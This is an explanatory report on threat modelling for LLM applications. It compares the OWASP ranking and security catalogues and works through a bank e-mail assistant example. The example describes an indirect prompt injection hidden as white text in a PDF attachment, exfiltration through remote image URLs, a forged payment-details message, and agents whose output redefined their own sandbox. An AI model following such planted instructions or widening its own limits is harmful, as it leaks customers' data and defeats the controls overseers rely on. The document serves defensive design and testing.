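The example uses scores. A simpler method would average the ranks, and the published accounts contain enough to test that.

Practitioners ranked prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not make the top ten on incidents alone, so its incident rank was eleventh or worse. With the vote weighted at 0.75 and incidents at 0.25, its average rank is at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where a lower number means a higher place on the list. The vote and the incident record agree on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. If disclosure came second on both measures and excessive agency third on both, their averages would be 2.0 and 3.0, and prompt injection would finish third.

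The exact ranks could be different, but under a plain weighted average of ranks, prompt injection could come first outright only if whichever risk came second in the vote ranked ninth or worse on incidents. That would be a very large disagreement between the vote and the incident record, and Invicti reports only two disagreements, over prompt injection and misinformation. So this method almost certainly did not produce the list.

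Invicti and Respan also describe the gap for misinformation as the widest. Prompt injection's gap is at least ten places, but with only ten candidates, a risk's ranks in the vote and on incidents could differ by at most nine. Either the ballot had more than ten candidates, or OWASP measured the gap in something other than ranks.

OWASP may have averaged scores, in which case a large enough lead in the vote would keep prompt injection first, as it does for risk A. Or it may have sorted the risks into tiers and used judgment within them. ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determines every final position, which fits an average of scores. Invicti instead says prompt injection stays first mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the missing incidents. If Invicti is right, that explanation affected the ranking and therefore needs to be sound.

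### The defence effect

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection attacks in a public database to a "defence effect". It argues that teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks are recorded there, so the count understates the risk.

This could well be true, but anyone could say the same about any risk with a low count. Companies also work hard to keep confidential data from leaking, and disclosure still ranks high in the record, so effort alone doesn't keep a count low. The argument needs evidence that the work on prompt injection succeeds.

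Companies could help test whether defences keep injection incidents rare by publishing how many attempts they blocked and how many succeeded. Many attempts with few successes would support OWASP. Comparing similar applications with strong and weak defences would give better evidence. If defences prevent incidents, the weakly defended applications should have far more of them. If both groups had the same low rate, defences could not explain it, and it would seem more likely that attackers rarely try injection or gain little when they do.

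Injection through images and audio offers another test of the defence effect. Invicti describes it as increasingly viable and mostly undefended. On OWASP's account, incidents should start to accumulate in the database as attackers take up the technique, because few defences exist to prevent them. If none were recorded for years, that would count against the defence effect.

OWASP's own advice makes the argument harder to accept. The project leads tell developers to assume that the model "will be fooled", and Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the defences that keep the count low must be mostly outside the model, in limits on what a fooled model can reach. But excessive agency ranked high in the incident record, which suggests that many companies lack those limits. DCOD credits filters that companies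 place in front of the model. Such filters would resolve the conflict, but DCOD gives no figures for how much they stop.

The two are also compatible if careless companies suffer many injections that are recorded under a different name.

### What a public database counts

In the support-ticket attack, the company's incident report will probably begin with the stolen database, because that is what the company noticed and what its customers care about. A classifier that has to choose one category could reasonably pick disclosure, or excessive agency if the report is mostly about the model's credentials. DCOD describes a similar real case, in which attackers used invisible characters in shared documents to get a Slack login code out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Sorting incidents by how the attackers got in would count this case as prompt injection, while sorting them by damage would count it as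 disclosure.

This would make prompt injection look rarer than it is even if nobody defended against it. The effect is fairly easy to check by reading a few hundred incidents that the classifiers filed under disclosure or excessive agency and recording how each one began. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset whose entries link to both OWASP lists and to ATLAS, would be a reasonable place to start.

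The choice of databases also matters. A vulnerability database normally lists flaws in named products, such as a bug in a widely used library. A bank that gave its own assistant too many permissions has no product to report and has good reasons not to disclose the mistake. A database of AI harms probably favours failures that outsiders can see. Journalists can easily report on a chatbot that gives the public a wrong answer, which may partly explain why misinformation scored so high. Neither kind of database includes undetected attacks, a gap that also affects ATLAS's maturity labels.

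Raw counts also give unequal events the same weight. DCOD describes an unofficial email connector, postmark-mcp, that secretly copied messages from about 300 organisations to an outside address. As a flaw in one package, this could be a single record, and so could the altered instructions in Amazon's Q coding extension, where a syntax error stopped the destructive code from running. The counts also don't show how many systems were exposed to each risk. Ten incidents would be far more alarming among a hundred agents than among a million chatbots.

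Prompt injection may therefore deserve first place for reasons other than the one OWASP gives. Miscounting and underreporting both lower its count in the record, and giving the record a quarter of the weight seems sensible while they do. The vote has weaknesses too, because voters can follow fashion and some of the people involved have a commercial interest in the subject. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, points out that Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company.

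Even if the defence effect were proven, teams would still have to decide where to direct their effort. The incident record, where it is accurate, reflects the risk that remains after companies have put defences in place. A team that has done nothing about prompt injection needs to know the risk without defences, so ranking prompt injection first is good advice for that team. The remaining risk is a better guide for a team with strong defences that is deciding how to use its next month of work. The defence effect gives that team a reason to keep its existing controls running, but the extra month might be better spent on misinformation.

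### From the field to one system

OWASP ranks risks across all the applications known to its voters or recorded in its databases. A threat model covers a single application, for which the ranking can be very different.

*LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* recommends checking whether a threat applies before scoring its likelihood and impact in light of the system's design and existing controls. To check whether a threat applies, Respan has the team name the feature that makes each of the ten entries reachable, such as document search for vector weaknesses or the list of tools for excessive agency. If the team can't name one, either the entry is irrelevant or the team's description of the system is incomplete.

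One version of the bank's assistant answers the public's questions from leaflets that bank staff wrote, and has no tools. Another version reads incoming email and can make payments. The illustrative scores for likelihood and impact each run from 1 to 5, and multiplying them gives the overall score.

| Threat | Leaflet assistant | Email and payment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
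| Misinformation | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Unbounded consumption | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

People will certainly try to inject prompts into the leaflet assistant, but they can only get a silly answer on their own screen. A customer acting on a wrong mortgage fee is much more serious, so the seventh entry on OWASP's list outranks the first, prompt injection. In the other version, anyone who can email the bank may be able to move money, so prompt injection ranks first again.

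These numbers are as subjective as the DREAD scores for the solar plants. Multiplying them also gives the same score to a nuisance that happens every day (5 × 1) and a disaster that hardly ever happens (1 × 5), although few banks would treat the two alike. The table is useful because the team has to give a reason for each number, which a colleague can then dispute.

OWASP also has an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), one of the nine frameworks in the crosswalk. A vulnerability score applies to a particular flaw, such as a payment tool that accepts any amount without confirmation. Each Top 10 entry covers a whole class of flaws, so no single score could fit them all. For example, Invicti reports that OWASP's severity scale for hidden context exposure, number eight on the list, runs from informational to critical when the exposed text helps an attacker run code on the company's servers.

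Excessive agency depends even more on the particular system, because agency can only be judged excessive relative to a task. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he doubts the entry's high rank. He argues that an AI system needs a lot of freedom to find and repair its own security holes, and that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency". Under OWASP's definition, being able to change code does not by itself give a repair agent excessive agency, since changing code is its job. The same permission would be excessive for the leaflet assistant. Maccherone's objection is stronger against a company that sees the entry ranked third and removes permissions from all its agents without asking what each one is for.

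## Linking threats to controls, with a worked example

After ranking its threats, a team has to choose controls for the highest-ranked ones. Threat-defence catalogues help by providing a table that marks which controls are relevant to each threat.

A complete entry in the table gives each control an owner, a lifecycle stage and a test. If the table only marks input filtering as a control for prompt injection, the bank still has to decide whether it or its supplier runs the filter, at which stage to build it, and how to check that it works. The main catalogues differ in which of these details they supply.

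### Sorting threats by where they arise

The OWASP AI Exchange, which Rob van der Veer founded in 2022, is the broadest of them. According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, it has more than 170 authors and over 300 pages. It covers every kind of AI, including systems of hand-written rules, and its authors have contributed 70 pages to a draft European cybersecurity standard under the AI Act.

The Exchange sorts threats by where they arise.

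- **Development-time threats** occur while somebody gathers the data and trains or obtains the model. Poisoning is the main example.
- **Input threats** come through ordinary use of the model. Prompt injection belongs here.
- **Other runtime threats** reach the running system by a different route, such as theft of users' prompts from a server.

A chart that OWASP calls the periodic table then lists the controls for each threat. There are more than 50 controls, in four groups: managing security, making the model resilient, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and limiting the damage it can do if manipulated.

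Few teams need the whole chart. A decision tree narrows it down with questions about the system, such as who trains the model, whether the application adds retrieved text to the model's input, and whether the model can trigger actions. Each answer adds threats or rules them out. The team then drops any threat that could do no harm in its case. For example, a team doesn't need to guard against model inversion if the training data isn't sensitive. OWASP mentions many organisations that had protected themselves against threats that didn't matter to them.

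Next, the team decides who must deal with each remaining threat and asks outside parties for evidence that they are dealing with theirs. If a supplier won't explain how it handles a risk, the bank can accept the risk, add its own protection, or choose another supplier.

Many entries in the Exchange explain how far a control reduces risk and where it falls short, which a mark in a table cannot show. In its entry on limiting how often people may query a model, OWASP's *Input threats* works through an attack that needs 10,000 queries. At one query a minute, the attack takes about 167 hours, or roughly a week, which gives the defender time to notice. A team can use its own figures instead. An attacker with 20 accounts would need just over eight hours, which is why OWASP also recommends a cap on total use. The limit does not stop an injection that works on the first attempt.

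### Creators and consumers

Google's SAIF starts from a diagram called the Risk Map, which Google (2025) describes as an architecture with four components (data, infrastructure, model and application). The map shows where 15 risks occur and links each to controls. Google's *Risks* adds whether each one can be mitigated by model creators, who train or develop models, by model consumers, who build products with them, or by both. Four risks belong to creators alone, five to consumers alone and six to both. A bank that rents its model therefore has 11 risks to mitigate.

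This divides responsibility quickly but coarsely. Google assigns prompt injection to both parties and lists three controls for it: checking inputs, adversarial training and testing, and checking outputs. The bank can test a rented model but usually can't retrain it. Google's *Focus on Agents*, an extension of the map, is more precise because it names who can implement each control.

None of those three controls limits what the model is allowed to do. Permissions appear under a separate risk, "rogue actions", Google's term for unintended actions by an agent, whether an attacker or a mistake causes them. Someone who copies only the controls listed under "prompt injection" will therefore have just filters and training. A careful reader will check both entries, since Google notes that prompt injection does more damage in combination with rogue actions.

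The division between creator and consumer risks also fails for data poisoning. Google assigns this risk to creators alone because it defines poisoning as tampering with training data. But it also names poisoning as the main security risk to the documents an agent retrieves, which usually belong to the consumer. A bank that skipped every creator-only risk could overlook poisoning in its own document store.

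### Requirements that somebody can check

The Cloud Security Alliance built its AI Controls Matrix for assessments and audits. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the current edition has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, including a model security domain with 13 controls. The spreadsheet classifies each objective by type of control, owner, place in the architecture, lifecycle stage and category of threat (Cloud Security Alliance, *AI Controls Matrix*). A team can therefore filter it by threat, even though it is arranged by control.

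Separate guidance covers five roles, from the model's provider to the customer who uses the finished service. The bank would probably count as an application provider. It can complete a 320-question questionnaire and submit the result to a registry, or hire an outside auditor to certify it. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes these assessment and audit materials as more consequential than the four objectives that the new edition added.

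Bregkou also compared all 247 objectives with five other frameworks. An objective has "no gap" if the other framework covers it and a "full gap" if it doesn't cover it at all.

| Other framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | Bregkou's rating of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, German criteria for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
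| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

The counts are more useful than the ratings. AIUC-1 has more full gaps than the EU AI Act but a better rating, because 97 of its 104 full gaps are ordinary company controls, such as physical security, that it deliberately leaves to other standards. Bregkou describes the NIST gaps as intentional too, but gives the NIST match the lowest rating. The comparison also covers only controls that are in the Matrix, so it can't show what the Matrix itself lacks.

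FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, starts from a product's features. The development version of its *Generative AI Platform* lists 39 capabilities, 23 threats and 18 controls for the kind of AI platform that cloud companies sell. A capability is something the platform can do, such as calling an outside tool. Most engineers can say which features they use, so features are an easier starting point than a list of attacks.

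FINOS's *Least Privilege for Plugins* links a capability to threats, a control and a requirement. The ability to use plugins exposes a system to two threats: a plugin with security holes and an unintended action by an agent. Both threats lead to the same control, and its requirement is that any tool the model calls "MUST operate with the least privileges required" for its intended function.

An auditor can check that if someone has written down the tool's function. A mail tool that can write to any address passes if the bank describes its function as "send e-mail", but fails if the description is "reply to the customer who wrote in". The quality of the test therefore depends on the description, which the catalogue can't supply.

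| Catalogue | Where the team starts | Who owns the control | How the team checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Exchange | Questions about the system | Decided for each threat, with the supplier | A separate chapter on testing |
| SAIF | A map of components | Model creator, consumer or both | A self-assessment questionnaire |
| AI Controls Matrix | Control objectives, filtered by role | Five roles | 320 questions and guidance for auditors |
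| FINOS catalogue | Capabilities of the platform | Not named in the plugin entry | A requirement worded as "MUST" |

### Other ways into the table

OWASP's *Threat Defense COMPASS 1.0* is a spreadsheet that brings threats, vulnerabilities and defences together on one dashboard, to help security managers set priorities across a company. OWASP's accompanying *Threat Defense COMPASS RunBook* (2025) explains how to use it. The spreadsheet covers planned AI projects and products that staff already use, such as Microsoft Copilot. Unlike the AI Exchange, it also covers outsiders who use AI to attack the company. According to Elevate Consult's *OWASP GenAI Security Understanding the Threat Defense COMPASS 1.0 Framework*, the method follows the loop "observe, orient, decide, act", which OWASP intends teams to repeat.

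AIDEFEND lists defences and links them to threats. Its creator, Edward Lee, explains in Help Net Security's *AIDEFEND* that he mapped every technique to threats in ATLAS, MAESTRO and the OWASP Top 10 lists for language models and machine learning. AIDEFEND offers four views of the collection, one organised by the seven tactics of D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences for ordinary networks. Starting from defences suits a team that has already bought one and wants to know which other threats it addresses. It is a poor way to find gaps, because a threat with no defence in the collection has no links to it.

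### NIST's unfinished overlays

Many American organisations already use SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls for information systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system, so a team that knows the catalogue wouldn't have to learn a new one for AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes five overlays, covering generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

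None of the five was finished when NIST last updated the project's page, on 20 October 2026. It had published a concept paper in August 2025 and, in January 2026, an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models. NIST (2026) planned to put the outline's content into two reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A. The October update changed the project's name from "Securing AI Systems" to "Super Intelligence Systems", because an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Earlier documents keep the old name, so a search may need both names.

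An e-mail assistant that acts for a bank would fall under the overlays for generative assistants and single agents. The only outline available covers neither, so for now the bank has to adapt SP 800-53 itself or use another catalogue.

### An instruction in an attachment

Suppose customers e-mail the bank's service desk and an assistant handles the messages. It reads the attachments, retrieves the customer's records and sends a reply. The bank rents the language model and wrote the rest of the application.

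The first half of the entry describes the threat. A stranger sends a PDF about a disputed payment. The page looks normal, but it contains a line of white text on the white background, with instructions for the assistant to find other customers' records and send them to an outside address.

| Field | Entry for the hidden instruction |
|---|---|
| Diagram element | The flow from the mailbox to the model, where it crosses the trust boundary between the public and the bank |
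| Lifecycle stage | Operation (an input threat in the AI Exchange) |
| ATLAS technique | Prompt injection, AML.T0051, in its indirect form |
| OWASP entry | LLM01:2026, prompt injection, made worse by LLM03:2026, excessive agency |
| Harm | Other customers' data leaves the bank (LLM02:2026) |

The analysis needs to cover two more flows in the diagram, from the customer records to the model and from the mail tool to the outside world. OWASP explains that an agent can leak sensitive data when it reads text an attacker controls, has access to the data, and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The bank's assistant meets all three conditions in normal use.

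Under a related guideline, the Agentic Rule of Two, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: handling untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or data, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. OWASP recommends human supervision where an agent needs all three. The bank could have an employee approve every reply, but on a busy service desk that would defeat much of the purpose of having an assistant. Alternatively, it could limit what the assistant can access, change and send until little damage is possible, and keep human approval for unusual cases.

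| Candidate control | Responsible party | Test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to ignore instructions in documents | Model supplier | The bank runs a set of known injections on each new version | Wordings that nobody has tried |
| Filter attachments for instructions | Bank | Hide instructions in white text, in pictures and in other languages | Text that the filter can't read or recognise |
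| Let the application retrieve only the sender's own record | Bank | Ask for a second customer's record from inside an attachment | A forged sender's address |
| Send replies only to the address on file | Bank | Name an outside address in an attachment | An attacker who controls the customer's mailbox |
| Send plain text and remove outside links | Bank | Ask for a reply that contains a remote image | False or misleading wording |
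| Have an employee approve unusual replies | Bank | Mix bad drafts with good ones and count how many the employee stops | Haste, and bad replies that look usual |

The third and fourth controls belong in ordinary program code. If the bank only writes "never look up another customer" in the system prompt, an attacker can try to override the rule with a message. The application should identify the sender and give the model only that person's record, and the model should have no way to request another. The bank has to build this in when it designs the record lookup, although PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS lists the mitigation for agents' permissions only under deployment.

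The attacker could still get around these controls by forging a real customer's email address. The application would then retrieve that customer's record and send the reply to the customer, as the fourth control requires. The hidden instruction could be to include in that reply a picture from the attacker's server, with the account balance in the picture's web address. If the customer's mail program loads the picture, it sends the balance to the attacker.

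Wiz, a cloud security company, describes a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that let a single crafted e-mail extract secrets through formatted output without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed it in May 2025. The fifth control closes this route, but a team that treated the mail tool as the only way out of the system would be unlikely to think of that control. The AI Exchange advises that a team need not treat indirect injection if it fears only leaks and the system can't send data to an attacker. EchoLeak is a reason to apply that advice carefully. The same guide warns about pictures and links, so a team should check for those before concluding that no data can get out.

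The attacker could also use the forged message to make the assistant tell the customer, from the bank's genuine address, that the bank's payment details have changed. This would leak no records and pass every permission check. Requiring human approval for any reply that mentions payment details would help, as would using fixed templates for such replies. Some risk will remain, and a named manager at the bank has to either accept it or restrict the assistant to drafting replies.

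### Running the tests

The bank can fill its test system with invented customers and check whether their details appear in outgoing mail or web addresses. This is a better test than reading the assistant's reply, which can contain a refusal even when the assistant has made the forbidden lookup.

The team should run the attacks once with every control on and again with the attachment filter off, because an attack that the filter stops never reaches the permission checks behind it. In a third run, the team should make those checks fail, for instance by disconnecting the service that matches senders to accounts. OWASP warns that some systems carry on without filtering when a component breaks, and that an attacker can cause the failure deliberately. If the checks fail, the assistant should stop and pass the message to a person.

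Like the threat model, these results go out of date when the model, prompt or tools change, so OWASP recommends recording the versions with each result and testing again.

### Two filters that miss the same attachments

A bank that doesn't trust one attachment filter may buy a second. Suppose each filter misses 10% of malicious attachments in testing. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% will get past both. The correct calculation is

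chance that both miss = (chance that A misses) × (chance that B misses what A missed).

Multiplying 10% by 10% gives the correct combined miss rate only if B catches the same share of the attachments A missed as of the others. The table shows what happens to 1,000 malicious attachments. In every row, each filter alone misses 100 of them.

| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Attachments that get past both |
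|---|---|
| 10% | 100 × 0.1 = 10 |
| 60% | 100 × 0.6 = 60 |
| 100% | 100 × 1.0 = 100 |

In the last row, the second filter adds only cost. The figure for a real pair of filters is likely to be well above the one in the first row. Both filters may be language models trained on the same published attacks. They may also rely on the same program to extract text from a PDF, so if that program ignores words inside pictures, neither filter will receive them.

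The bank can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same attachments and counting the ones that both miss. The overlap can't be calculated from each supplier's own detection rate. A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. For example, the bank could compare the text in the file with the text a person would see on the page, which would reveal white text on a white background.

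Attackers can also keep trying. If 1% of attempts get through and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If 6% get through, at least one success is almost certain. Real attempts aren't independent, which usually helps the attacker, because a wording that worked once is likely to work again.

### Limiting the damage

The number of records that leak is the number of successful attacks multiplied by the number of records each one can reach. Filters reduce the number of successful attacks, and permissions reduce the number of records each attack can reach.

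In the middle row of the table, 60 of 1,000 malicious attachments get past both filters. We assume that an assistant with wide access can read and send out 500 records before anyone notices. If the application gives it only the supposed sender's record, it can leak at most one.

| | 500 records within reach | 1 record within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters on, 60 attacks succeed | 30,000 | 60 |
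| No filters, 1,000 attacks succeed | 500,000 | 1,000 |

With these figures, a system with narrow permissions and no filters leaks far less than one with wide permissions and two filters. The filters cut losses by a factor of about 17, and the narrow permissions cut them by a factor of 500. The filters would cut losses more than the permissions in some other systems, such as one where the assistant could never reach more than three records.

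The permission check can also fail. If it fails in one of every 100 successful attacks and exposes 500 records each time, the average loss per attack is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 500 = 5.99 records, so 60 attacks leak about 360, still a small fraction of 30,000. The check also tends to fail on different occasions from the filters, because it compares an account number with a sender and never reads the attachment, so clever wording doesn't affect it. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* makes this case for limiting an agent's access to data and tools, and calls such limits "deterministic controls".

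Permissions can't prevent harm done through actions the assistant needs to take for its job. The false message about payment details reaches one customer through a channel the assistant is supposed to use, and that message could cost the customer more than the loss of many records would. The filters are therefore worth keeping, even though they are the weaker control in the table.

### What a link leaves out

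A link in a catalogue shows that somebody considered a control relevant to a threat, but seldom how well the control works. The wording is usually cautious. For example, Google's *Risk Self Assessment* reports controls that "may help mitigate" a risk, and RAND's control table describes what each measure "helps" to do.

FINOS seems to have provided for more exact mappings. In November 2025, its *Least Privilege for Plugins* had a "Strength" column beside the link to SAIF's control on permissions, with a value of 0. This was probably a default that nobody had filled in, since the two controls are almost identical. The column, which is absent from the 2026 version, would have rated how closely two catalogues match, not how many attacks the control stops. FINOS calls another of its mappings, to a collection of detection rules for agents, "one-way and lossy" because the rules address something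 close to each control's purpose without being equivalent to it.

Teams need the omitted information to follow OWASP's advice, which is to weigh the cost of each control against how effectively it addresses the threat. OWASP also warns that many controls are expensive or can make the model less accurate. The periodic table cannot provide a control's cost or effectiveness for a particular bank.

The catalogues can fairly omit a detection rate for filters, because a filter has no single rate. The rate depends on the attacks in the test, the model, the language of the documents, and whether the attacker knows about the filter and can adapt to it. A figure from another organisation's chatbot might mislead the bank more than having no figure. OWASP's calculation for limiting queries avoids this problem by giving a method, and a similar approach would work for other controls. An entry on filters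 could include a method for measuring joint misses, and an entry on permissions could include one for counting the records one session can reach.

Catalogues could also report whatever evidence they have for each control. ATLAS already labels attack techniques by whether anyone has seen them outside a laboratory. A similar label for controls might distinguish a defence that has only been proposed from one that survived attackers who knew how it worked, and give the date of the test and the system tested.

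Without such information, people tend to count marks. A system with two attachment filters gets two marks against prompt injection, and a system with only a strict limit on records gets one. In SAIF's entry for prompt injection, the limit wouldn't get a mark.

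## What these frameworks add to general application security

The most effective controls on the bank's e-mail assistant limited which records it could fetch and where it could send replies. Security engineers have recommended limits like these for decades, and an engineer who had never heard of prompt injection might have proposed both, so it is fair to ask how much a separate catalogue for generative AI adds.

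The argument for separate catalogues is that a language model takes in instructions and data through the same channel, behaves differently from one run to the next, can be attacked through its training data and weights, and can set off actions with its output. The argument against them is that most damage still comes through faults every security team knows, such as excess permissions and stolen passwords, and that a new list may distract a team from those faults.

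### SQL injection and prompt injection

SQL is the language in which programs query most databases. Suppose the bank's website looks up a balance by pasting whatever a customer types between the quotation marks of this query:

`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = 'Jones'`

An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` in place of the name. The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command:

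`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row, and the attacker gets everyone's balance.

A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder, `owner = ?`, and sends the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it uses the name, so nothing in the name can change that structure. The database searches for a customer called `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody.

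Nobody has established an equivalent for language models. A developer can put a retrieved document between markers and tell the model to treat everything inside as data, but the markers are also text, so an attacker can imitate them, as HiddenLayer's researchers did with OpenClaw. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, there is no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that the flaw is architectural.

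The opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that SQL injection exploits a flaw in syntax, whereas prompt injection exploits the model's intended function. A database never has a good reason to treat a customer's name as a command, but a language model often has a good reason to act on a document's contents, such as when an employee asks it to fill in a form by following the attached notes. According to the piece, this is a conscious choice of functionality over security, and probably no one can fully prevent prompt injection.

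### When is a threat fixed?

A team can mark an SQL injection flaw as fixed once it has parameterised the query, and can use an automated test to check that nobody later undoes the change. According to the same piece, defenders can offer only statistical assurance against prompt injection, with wide uncertainty.

If the bank tries 1,000 injections and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. When the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of working, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The test therefore rules out a success rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but a rate of one in 1,000 remains quite possible. As with the attachment filters, the result applies only to the kinds of attack and the version of the model tested. Ordinary security also deals in probabilities, such as the chance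 that an attacker guesses a password, but the defender can calculate that chance from how the system generates passwords.

The entry for prompt injection in a threat model should stay open, with a measured rate and a date, but the team can close a particular consequence. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in llama_index, a library for connecting models to data. The library ran Python code written by the model without checking it, so an attacker who could influence the prompt could run code on the server. Confining the code to a sandbox, an isolated space with few permissions, would largely close that route, even though the model would be as easy to fool as before.

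Parameterized queries, the standard remedy for SQL injection, can also stop working when a model generates the query. One component of LangChain, a toolkit for building language-model applications, had the model turn a user's question into a database query. Parameters keep a value from changing the command around it, but here the attacker could influence the whole command. A developer has to limit the damage another way, for instance by connecting through a database account that can read only what the user may see.

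### Weights and actions

An attacker can change parts of a model other than its weights, which nobody can review line by line. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter, a small add-on that adjusts a model, can change its behaviour while leaving the original weights intact. A bank that checked the original weights file against its published hash would find nothing wrong. A tampered tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, can change how the model receives dangerous strings.

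Familiar controls such as allowlists and sandboxes can fail when a model can take actions. Help Net Security describes flaws in two coding agents, programs in which a model writes and runs code. Cursor's agent could run allowlisted commands, such as `git branch`, without asking for approval. An attacker who tampered with the agent's working environment could make these commands deliver an attack, and they would still run automatically because they were on the allowlist. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, the agent's own output could redefine the boundary of the sandbox meant to contain it.

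AI catalogues seem most useful for showing engineers where to apply old security principles, more than for supplying new ones. For example, the rule that an untrusted program must not set the limits of its own sandbox is much older than language models, but an engineer new to AI could know the rule well and still not realise that the model counts as the untrusted program.

### 529 published vulnerabilities

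For the software supply chain, the same survey recommends that AI developers adopt mature practices, including signed files, dependency scanning and sandboxed loading of models. The study by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of how much these practices would help. They collected 529 vulnerabilities, reported from late 2022 onwards, in 77 open-source projects for building or running language-model applications. They call all of these CVEs, after the public register of software vulnerabilities. Two researchers labelled the causes independently, and a third settled disagreements.

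| Cause | Vulnerabilities | Their classification |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal, which reaches files outside the permitted folder | 121 | Traditional |
| Injection of commands, scripts or code | 91 | Traditional |
| Improper access control | 76 | Traditional |
| Other general faults | 143 | Traditional |
| Unsafe handling of models, prompt templates, datasets and retrieved material | 54 | Specific to language models |
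| Prompt injection through unchecked output | 24 | Specific to language models |
| Faults in LLMOps workflows | 16 | Specific to language models |
| Faults in distributed training | 4 | Specific to language models |

Traditional faults make up 431 of the 529, or 81.5%. The true share is arguably higher, because many of the other 98 are traditional faults in new places. The largest group among them is 28 cases of unsafe deserialisation, or turning a saved file back into working objects without checking it. Some model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file. Security engineers knew this long before anyone used pickle to share language models.

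If we also count template injection, memory corruption and path traversal in model files as traditional, along with the 20 faults in workflows and distributed training, only 34 of the 529 remain, or about 6%. These are 24 prompt injections and ten cases of unsafe loading of datasets or retrieved material. Much of the study's 18.5% therefore depends on which faults the researchers classed as traditional.

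The study is good evidence about the flaws people report in popular open-source tools, but much weaker evidence about what causes the most harm. Like the databases behind OWASP's ranking, it leaves out most mistakes that companies make in their own applications. A register of flaws in named products is also poorly suited to recording a general weakness, such as the fact that a model may follow a planted instruction. Of the 529 reports, 348 came from huntr, a site that pays people for finding bugs, so the mix partly reflects what those people look for. Only four came from projects for plugins and tool calling, too few to say much about agents.

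Wang and colleagues also searched the public internet for these products. Of the 63,243 services that responded, 45.6% appeared to have at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. The researchers inferred this from version numbers, so they may have misjudged some services. Even so, the owners of the affected services probably need a software update more urgently than an AI threat catalogue.

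A flaw in one package can also spread to the packages built on it. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) traced 180 known vulnerabilities, which affected an average of 8.3 packages at the first step of dependency, 142.1 at the second and 237.8 at the third. A team that lists only the packages it chose directly will miss most of its exposure to such flaws.

### How attackers reached LiteLLM

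In March 2026, as part of one such chain, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package on PyPI, the registry Python programmers download packages from. LiteLLM lets an application call many companies' models through one interface.

The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner. Akamai (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of it on 19 March, using an access token stolen three weeks earlier through a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's code repository. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that their build system did not pin Trivy to a specific version and ran it in the same environment as every other step. That environment also held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, which the compromised scanner passed to the attackers.

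According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the malware then collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. One of the two versions ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

The size of the incident is less certain. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads over 2 hours and 32 minutes, while Willison (2026) cites 46,996 over 46 minutes. The rates are roughly 780 and 1,020 downloads a minute, so much of the difference comes from the length of the period. Neither figure counts victims, since automated systems may download the same package many times.

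No step in this account depends on fooling a language model. GitLab classifies the case as "embedded malicious code", a general type of software weakness. Three days later, the same campaign compromised Telnyx, a telephony package, which is good evidence that the attackers did not need anything specific to AI. A STRIDE analysis would have had a fair chance of finding the exposed credentials if its system diagram had included LiteLLM's build system.

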